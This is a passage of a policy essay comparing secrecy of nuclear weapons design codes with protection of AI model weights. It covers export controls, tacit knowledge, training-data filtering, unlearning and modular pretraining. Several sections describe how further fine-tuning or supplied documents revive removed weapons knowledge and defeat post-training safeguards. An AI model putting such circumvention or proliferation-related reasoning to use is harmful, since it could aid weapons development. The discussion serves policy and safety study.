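Bertrand Goldschmidt, who worked in the French program, wrote that France would have saved several years if it had known in the 1960s what *The Progressive* published in 1979. The four Argonne scientists who reviewed that article thought any well-qualified group would work out the ideas for itself. France did, but Goldschmidt's account suggests it took years. This is probably the best testimony that secrecy delayed an advanced weapon. But France lacked an idea, and a good computer program would not necessarily have supplied it. China took only three years, although Soviet help with weapon design and material production may explain part of its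 speed.

Codes matter more when a country can't test, because its designers have to trust the calculation. The 1992 study warned that advanced software, particularly if a nuclear weapon state had validated it, could raise confidence in even a primitive, untested weapon. Validating a code means comparing its predictions with the results of real explosions, so whoever obtained a validated code would get some of the benefit of those tests without carrying them out. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis reports that 10 to 30% of American nuclear tests served to check codes instead of trying out a particular weapon. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests, so at least 100 checked codes, more than twice the 45 tests in China's entire program.

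The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) applied similar reasoning to the codes themselves. By then, many research centers outside the weapons program could write sophisticated simulations. The group recommended keeping existing classified codes secret, but classifying a new code only if it contained weapon design information or secret material properties, relied on special weapon methods, or included adjustments to match nuclear tests or other classified experiments.

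The countries best placed to use a good code already have nuclear weapons. In a 1998 study described by GAO, the Energy Department found that the benefit of a fast computer depended even more on having relevant test data than on the complexity of the weapon. It expected China to benefit most, especially under a test ban. India and Pakistan could also make better use of fast computers after their tests of May 1998. Secrecy about codes is therefore more likely to have slowed improvements to existing arsenals than the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries.

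### The dispute over supercomputer exports

American officials argued for two decades about selling foreigners the machines that run these codes. Cray Research introduced its first supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and in 1984 the United States and Japan, then the main suppliers, agreed to coordinate their export controls. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that the controls worked until the second half of the 1980s, because there were few supercomputers and they were so large and so dependent on the manufacturer's support that a buyer could hardly hide one.

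By 1990 the companies wanted to sell supercomputers to Brazil, Israel and India. The Wisconsin Academy Review article conceded that a country could build its first bomb without a supercomputer, but its argument concerned later weapons. The Energy Department estimated that one major component of a 1955 weapon had taken about 180 physical tests to develop, and that the same job needed fewer than five by 1990 because computers had replaced the others.

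According to the same article, inspectors could not monitor how a general-purpose computer was used. India already had a Cray that ran only a monsoon forecasting program, so an audit would easily reveal any other use. On a university machine, hundreds of people would run their own programs, and a physicist studying fusion energy might use the same methods as a bomb designer.

One of the article's examples weakens the case for secret codes, though. It cites a 1987 Pentagon-sponsored study which found that Israeli scientists were writing their own hydrogen bomb codes but did not yet have the means to carry out the calculations. If that was correct, American secrecy had not stopped them from writing codes, and the controls on computers were doing more to hold them back. The article also cites a congressional investigation which found that two Israelis got into a Cray computer at Los Alamos by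 dialing in from a technician's garage, after the laboratory had refused them access.

Export controls on computers became harder to maintain as ordinary computers improved. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to Johnston, President Clinton's 1993 reforms raised the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. From January 1996, civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license. Buyers could also combine cheaper machines, and the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high performance computer.

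Opponents of looser export rules worried mainly about countries that would never test. Senator John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, warned in 1989 that a country could acquire an arsenal without exploding a single device. The opponents' position grew stronger in 1997, when it emerged that American computers had reached Russian and Chinese institutes. GAO (1998) reported that 17 computers had been sent illegally to one Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress tightened the rules in November 1997. The 1996 decision to loosen them had relied on a Stanford University study. In a separate review of that decision, *Export Controls* (1998), GAO found that the study lacked evidence for its claim that the machines were impossible to control. GAO called the whole control system ineffective in the title of its 2000 report, *Export Controls*.

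The dispute produced many arguments about what a supercomputer could do but little evidence that lacking one had delayed a particular weapon. Controls on supercomputers could not last, since an ordinary phone is now much faster than the threshold of 7,000 MTOPS, or seven billion operations a second. Because almost any country can now buy enough computing power for calculations that once required a Cray, secrecy about codes and test data probably matters more than it did in 1985.

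### Skill that a file does not contain

A stolen code may be of little use without people who know its limits. Sociologists call such skill tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully write down. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb*, distinguish it from explicit knowledge, which people can store in documents or computer files. In a 1995 paper, they argued that weapon design depends so much on tacit knowledge that the ability to build nuclear weapons could partly disappear if designers stopped practicing.

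The shielding problem shows how a code's limits can stay hidden. Suppose a programmer sets the absorption figure at 0.505 per centimeter instead of the true 0.5. For a slab 4 cm thick, the predicted fraction of neutrons that get through is only 2% too low, which a rough experiment might not reveal. For a slab 40 cm thick, it is 18% too low. The programmer knows that colleagues checked the code only on thin slabs, and would distrust the 40 cm result. Someone with a stolen copy who doesn't know how the code was tested would have no reason to trust one result less than the other.

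Weapons design codes are inexact. According to Dennis, American designers were often content if a test came within 25% of their prediction, so they needed experience to tell a normal discrepancy from a sign of trouble. The laboratories took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people at that level.

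Dennis gives Livermore as an example. The laboratory opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet its first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing. The example is a little weaker than it looks, because the laboratory was deliberately trying unfamiliar designs and materials and might have succeeded if it had copied an existing design.

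The Soviet Union copied an American bomb design using documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs. The 1992 study cites an estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program at least two years. Dennis emphasizes that Soviet scientists still spent four years building a nuclear industry and learning for themselves what the Americans already knew how to do. Written secrets thus probably saved the Soviets considerable time but did not replace practical skill.

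Researchers disagree about how much Pakistan gained from the bomb design it reportedly received from China in the early 1980s. Kroenig cites the view that Pakistan would have had great difficulty producing its own. Dennis thinks the design had little effect on the speed of the program. He cites press reports that China also sent enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990. If both dates are right, Pakistan had a design and some material for about eight years before it had a weapon. Either it lacked the skill to manufacture one or its leaders chose to wait, and a better code would not have shortened the delay in either case.

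Tacit knowledge does not protect a secret forever. Dennis himself gives the counterexample of PCR, a method of copying DNA. Only a few gifted technicians could once make it work, but any laboratory can now buy a machine that does it. A code can also become easier to use as its developers add error messages, worked examples and checks against tests. The test data and input decks on Wen Ho Lee's tapes could have helped a newcomer because they show how experienced people used the programs.

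### What the statistics on nuclear assistance can show

Kroenig tried to measure how much outside help matters. He compiled data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and recorded whether each had received "sensitive nuclear assistance", which he defined as help with designing and building weapons, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with building plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. He then estimated how this assistance changed a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons, allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors.

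Assistance raised the risk by 711%, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. Among the 18 countries with weapons programs, the increase was 338%, or about 4.4 times. The second figure is the fairer comparison, because a country that wants a bomb is more likely to seek help, but it is very uncertain. Kroenig's standard error gives a 95% range from about 1.1 times to 17 times, and even that may be too narrow with so few new nuclear states. A large industrial base mattered more than assistance, raising the risk about 31 times in the full sample.

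These figures don't show the effect of software alone, because Kroenig's category does not record codes separately. His list of recipients shows that even the broader effect of design help is hard to isolate.

| Kind of help received | Recipients | Recipients with nuclear weapons by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design and material production | Israel, Pakistan, Libya | Israel, Pakistan |
| Material production only | China, Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, North Korea | China |
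| Weapon design only | None | None |

Two of the three countries that received design help got the bomb, compared with one of the other nine. Chance could easily produce a gap this large. If design help made no difference and three of the twelve recipients were going to succeed anyway, about 13% of the time, at least two of them would be among the three that received design help. Suppliers also did not choose recipients at random, and may have shared designs with the countries they most expected to succeed. No statistical method can separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of material and training without a country that received only a design or a code.

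Two other studies can't show what a computer program contributed either, because they treat nuclear cooperation as a whole. *Spreading Temptation* examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and finds that peaceful assistance also makes weapons more likely. *Supply to Deny* responds that such studies overshadow the role of nuclear supply in efforts to stop proliferation.

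### How large the effect probably was

Secrecy about design codes probably did very little to delay countries' first nuclear weapons. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that it set back any country's first bomb by more than a year. The Manhattan Project, the Nth Country Experiment and the history of failed programs all support this conclusion, although each has weaknesses as evidence. Countries that stopped short of a weapon mostly lacked fissile material, competent management or the political will to continue.

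Secrecy may well have had a larger effect on advanced weapons. There is perhaps a 60% chance that keeping codes and the test results in them secret slowed at least one nuclear state's advanced designs by a year or more. The evidence is much thinner here, consisting mainly of expert opinion, the obvious value of test data to countries that can't test, and the French experience, which concerned an idea rather than a code. Nobody outside the programs can say how much of any delay was due to secrecy about codes and how much to secrecy about designs and tests.

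Delaying a nuclear weapon can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent one. The 1992 study notes that the Gulf War might have gone very differently if Iraq had already had several working weapons. But secrecy delays a program only when missing knowledge is what holds it back. This is most likely in a country that has nuclear weapons and wants better ones without testing. It could also be true of a state or terrorist group that stole nuclear material but had no experienced designers. Selden, who later made a career in weapons work, thought that a terrorist group with great technical skill and ample resources could build a bomb.

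Strict protection makes most sense for codes that designers have adjusted to match nuclear test results, and for the input decks used with them. It makes less sense for general transport codes such as MCNP, because copies already exist outside the licensing system and open-source programs do similar work.

The value of keeping AI model weights secret similarly depends on what the model knows and who would use it. Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, because programs would still need skilled people and competent organizations, and AI could also help analysts find hidden nuclear plants. That is a good argument about countries that have no nuclear material, but it is less reassuring about a country that has the material and lacks only experienced designers, particularly if a model could teach some of the judgment that a stolen code leaves out.

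## How general-purpose model weights differ from weapons codes

A stolen design code runs only the calculations its user knows how to request, while a language model can also help its user work out what to request. Most users of a language model also have no interest in weapons. Such differences limit how far the rules for codes can apply to weights, although each can be at least partly addressed.

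### One job or many

A weapons design code has one purpose and few users, all with security clearances, so other people lose almost nothing when it is kept secret. A frontier model helps people with programming, medicine, law and homework, and they would lose that help if its weights were classified.

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models were a small example of the harm from restricting a general-purpose model, since they made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for 19 days. *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a very limited group and agreed to let the US government vet each customer. Individual review works for MCNP because RSICC sent out only about 3,000 copies in fiscal 2024. At that rate, reviewing a million customers would take about 330 years.

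Antipov's headline, which means "Neural networks equated with the atomic bomb", goes back to a speech that CIA director John Ratcliffe gave at an Amazon Web Services conference on June 30. AFP reported the speech the same day, and Digital Journal carried the story as *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026). In the CIA's text of the speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) thought it fair to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He was talking about how powerful the models are, and he did not mention nuclear secrets or suggest treating weights as Restricted Data. In the same speech he wanted new tools for "every officer in every position", but no agency would want to give a weapons code to every officer.

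An agency can avoid most of the disruption of classifying a general-purpose model by classifying only the copy it has trained on weapons data. The NNSA already keeps a commercial model on isolated computers while the developer continues to sell the public version. A weapons-trained copy would have about as few users as a weapons design code, so classifying it would not affect anyone outside. This approach fails if the public version contains Restricted Data, because the developer then has no unclassified version to sell. It therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can separate weapons knowledge from the rest of a model.

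### Removing the secret part

Deleting the secret input deck and data library usually removes the classified information from a transport code. Model weights have no such file to delete, because training spreads each fact over many numbers.

The most reliable method so far is to leave the dangerous text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. A milder one had a small language model review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing. The filtered models kept their general abilities but still performed poorly on the removed subject after 10,000 steps of further training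 on it. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

O'Brien and colleagues did not consider 10,000 training steps a large number, because an attacker who can run a hundred can probably run more. They thought finding good text to train on would be harder. This is encouraging for nuclear weapons, because the government already guards the documents that contain the best text.

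Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models, which suggests they would work better still on commercial-size models, although nobody has shown this publicly.

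Filtering nuclear weapons information out of training data poses a problem that filtering medical information does not, because AI developers do not have the classification guides that list exactly what is secret. They therefore have to remove whole subjects or depend on hints from the government, such as the indicators that the NNSA gave Anthropic. A record of the removed documents would also be sensitive. The Energy Department still withholds the reading list of Livermore's Nth Country team, and the list of documents removed by a good filter would be longer.

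Filtering training data removes a body of facts much more effectively than it removes a skill. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone would soon be able to download, after removing material on cyberattacks from its training. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the earlier K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. K3.1 Pro is a very good programmer, and finding a flaw in a program takes much the same ability as fixing one. It also builds on K3, so the cuts probably could not remove what K3 had already learned.

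Weapons knowledge is part fact and part skill. A model could only learn the dimensions of a particular warhead from a document or guess them. The physics needed to estimate how a device behaves is closer to a skill, and a model learns most of it from ordinary textbooks.

A developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model can try unlearning, further training intended to remove it. The usual methods adjust weights that also hold everything else the model has learned, and the dangerous knowledge tends to come back. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move that knowledge into a part of the model they could delete. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. They added new experts, let text on the dangerous subject change only those,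 and trained the old experts to handle ordinary text without them. Then they deleted the new experts and used a conventional unlearning method to suppress what was left.

The table shows how a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. The original model scored 83.2%, while guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Score after removal | Score after 250 million tokens of ordinary further training |
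|---|---|---|
| Best conventional unlearning | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Removable experts, attached during the further training and then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Removable experts, deleted before the further training | 32.4% | 63.0% |

The last row matters most for weights that anyone can download. The better figure of 42.8% applies when the developer does the further training with the extra experts in place to absorb any knowledge the training revives. People who download the public model do not have those experts. In the experiment closest to their situation, the score returned to 62.9%, its level before the conventional unlearning step.

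Tests can also make unlearning look more successful than it is. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that a model's overall exam score can stay high while it loses safe knowledge close to the removed subject. A model that had unlearned weapon physics might also have lost knowledge of reactor safety or radiation medicine. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a more robust method but still warns practitioners not to rely on unlearning as a complete guarantee.

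Developers get better results when they plan before training to separate sensitive knowledge from the rest of the model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, confined knowledge of a chosen subject to designated weights during training, then set those weights to zero. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each of several sensitive subjects its own small module that an operator can switch off. One subject was nuclear physics, which the model learned partly from the Energy Department's public research repository. With a module off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained without that data. One training run covered five combinations of subjects, which would have taken five runs with data filtering.

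The modules also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. When only half of the training data was labeled, filtering barely worked because the unlabeled sensitive text remained in the training set. With modules, much of what the model learned from unlabeled text still ended up in the right module. That would be useful to a weapons laboratory, whose archives contain much material that no one has reviewed for classification.

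This is the best available reply to the claim that nobody can separate knowledge in weights, but it poses a problem for classification. In the nuclear physics experiment, each batch of specialized text also had a 50% chance of changing the shared core of the model. If weights take the highest classification of anything in their training set, the core would remain classified after the operator deleted the module. A laboratory could set that chance to zero, or it could use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the core untouched. Low-rank adaptation did about as well in the same tests, although its small files interfered with one another when combined. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion weights, far smaller than commercial ones, and do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

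### Answers that nobody supplied

Officials can limit what a code reveals by controlling what goes into it. The solver, data library and input deck determine its results, and a reviewer can inspect all three. If the input deck describes a hospital wall, the output will contain no information about a warhead.

Training data do not set such clear limits on what a model can do. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that contained only occasional French phrases. People can also work out secrets from public information. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used such information to design a nuclear weapon on paper, and the government classified his work, according to Zhang and Henderson. A model that reasons as well as a good physics student might do the same for many people.

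A model can also use facts that its weights don't contain. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and their filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. An extra safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text prevented this, but no defense they tried held when an attacker combined further training with supplied documents. Any model with a search tool can look things up, so a filter limits what the weights contain much better than it limits what a user can get from the system. Zhang and Henderson want government tests to cover AI systems that might reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research, but they leave open when such a synthesis would become classified.

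A code can produce secrets from public inputs too. Someone who guesses at a weapon's layout and runs it through MCNP with public cross sections gets results that may be classified. But the user has to supply the guess, and running a transport code would not have given France the idea it lacked for its hydrogen bomb.

A common argument is that lack of knowledge seldom stops anyone from building a nuclear weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a proposal for testing whether models help people build weapons of mass destruction, names the theft and smuggling of fissile material as the main nuclear risk. The history of first nuclear weapons supports this argument, but it is less convincing for a state that already has the material and wants advanced weapons it cannot test. The framework excludes experts from its trials because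 it assumes they do not need a model's help, so a test built this way would miss any help a model gave to that state's weapons scientists.

### Whether the answer is right

People come to trust a weapons code slowly, as programmers compare its results with experiments and, for design codes, with nuclear tests, and as experienced users learn where it fails. A language model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so users cannot tell from the writing which answers are correct.

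In Moonshot's stress test of factual accuracy, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. If a technical answer rests on ten claims, each with an independent 8.3% chance of being false, all ten would be true about 42% of the time (0.917^10). A reader who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one is then in a worse position than the holder of an unfamiliar weapons code, which at least applies the same equations every time. The calculation is only a rough guide, because ordinary questions are probably easier than those in a stress test and errors tend to cluster.

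This unreliability also limits what a laboratory can do with a model. If a transport code predicts the measured results for slabs 4 and 6 cm thick, its users have good reason to trust it at 5 cm, but a chatbot that gets both right may still be wrong about the 5 cm slab.

Errors are not a reliable safeguard, though. They protect a secret only from people who cannot check the answers, and the people with the most dangerous plans may have a physicist and a transport code. The errors are also becoming rarer. K3 was three months older, and at its rate the ten-claim answer would have been entirely true only 7% of the time.

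### Months against decades

Los Alamos has been improving MCNP since 1977, whereas Moonshot replaced K3 after 99 days. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026, and its replacement, K3.1 Pro, solved more than twice as many tasks on the company's own test. Between the two releases, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint study of K3's hacking ability (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)), so by late October the study covered a model that Moonshot had already replaced.

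Classification procedures suit the pace at which weapons codes change, but AI models change faster. The Energy Department's classification director has 90 days to rule on new information, nearly the whole interval between the two Kimi models. Under the 180-day rule for working papers, a laboratory that retrained its model every three months and kept it within one group might not have to review any version until it filed one permanently. Buying new technology can take even longer. Ratcliffe said that acquisition and security checks at the CIA had often taken three years or more, by which time the technology was out of date. He aims to complete most purchases within six months.

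Fast replacement also weakens voluntary restraint. Moonshot made its cuts so that K3.1 Pro would not exceed what freely available models could already do. By Moonshot's own count, an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the hacking test, above K3.1 Pro's 81%. Someone looking for a free hacking tool could choose the DeepSeek model instead.

Secrets do not become outdated this quickly, however. An old model still contains the secrets in its weights after a newer one is released, and the Energy Department's list from the 1990s classified even primitive and obsolete weapon designs. Keeping a model's general ability secret may be useful for only a few months, until a competitor catches up, but if its weights contain a warhead's dimensions, keeping them secret will matter as much in thirty years as keeping the design itself secret. A laboratory can also freeze a model, as it freezes a version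 of a code, and accept that it will fall behind commercial models.

### Imitations of codes, and agents that run them

These differences nearly disappear for a surrogate, a neural network trained to imitate a physics code. A surrogate has one purpose and few users, and the laboratory can test it against the code at any time, so the rules for weapons codes fit it well.

A surrogate is unreliable outside the range of its examples. Suppose a laboratory runs its code for slabs of 0, 2 and 4 cm, which let through 100%, 36.8% and 13.5% of the neutrons, and fits a parabola to the three results. At 3 cm the parabola predicts 20.2%, reasonably close to the true 22.3%, but at 8 cm it predicts 87%, when the true figure is 1.8%. A neural network can follow a curve far more closely than a parabola can, but it is just as untrustworthy outside the range of its examples. The solver avoids this problem because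 it calculates each slab afresh. Someone who stole a surrogate without the code would therefore need to know which problems it had learned from to judge which of its results to trust.

Some work on surrogate models is public. *CTF4Nuclear* (2026) offers shared data for comparing models of fission and fusion systems, and its developers consider the data benign because its reactor designs are meant only for producing energy. This reasoning follows the Energy Department's own distinction between civilian reactors and weapons, and it could not apply to a surrogate of a weapons design code.

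An AI agent, by contrast, still uses the code. The agent is a language model that can run programs, and a user might ask it for the thinnest slab that stops 99% of the neutrons. It writes an input deck for 4 cm, runs the solver and finds that 13.5% of the neutrons get through. It tries 8 cm and gets 1.8%, then 10 cm and gets 0.7%, and after one more run settles on about 9.25 cm. The model chooses what to try next and the solver does the physics, so the answer is sound even if the model is bad at arithmetic. The model could help an inexperienced person with a stolen code write decks and interpret error messages, and running the code would expose many of the model's mistakes.

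For this reason, AI agents strengthen the case for controlling codes that are hard to replace, such as weapons design codes. They add less to the case for controlling MCNP, because an agent can run the open-source OpenMC instead.

MCNP is licensed to named individuals, and it is unclear how one person's license applies to an AI agent that runs the code all night on that person's behalf. If the agent is a hosted model, the AI company's computers receive the input files and results, and perhaps the source code, so the company's staff might need licenses, as the administrators of a university cluster do.

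On a classified network, an agent could run a weapons code hundreds of times a day, and someone would have to protect and perhaps review the input deck and output from each run. The laboratories may also want to train models on those files, and Congress has encouraged the general idea. According to CSIS, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to have its laboratories develop AI models with industry, and it calls for "self-improving AI models". If a model improved itself using a weapons code's results, the laboratory would have to treat the model like the code, even if it began as a public model.
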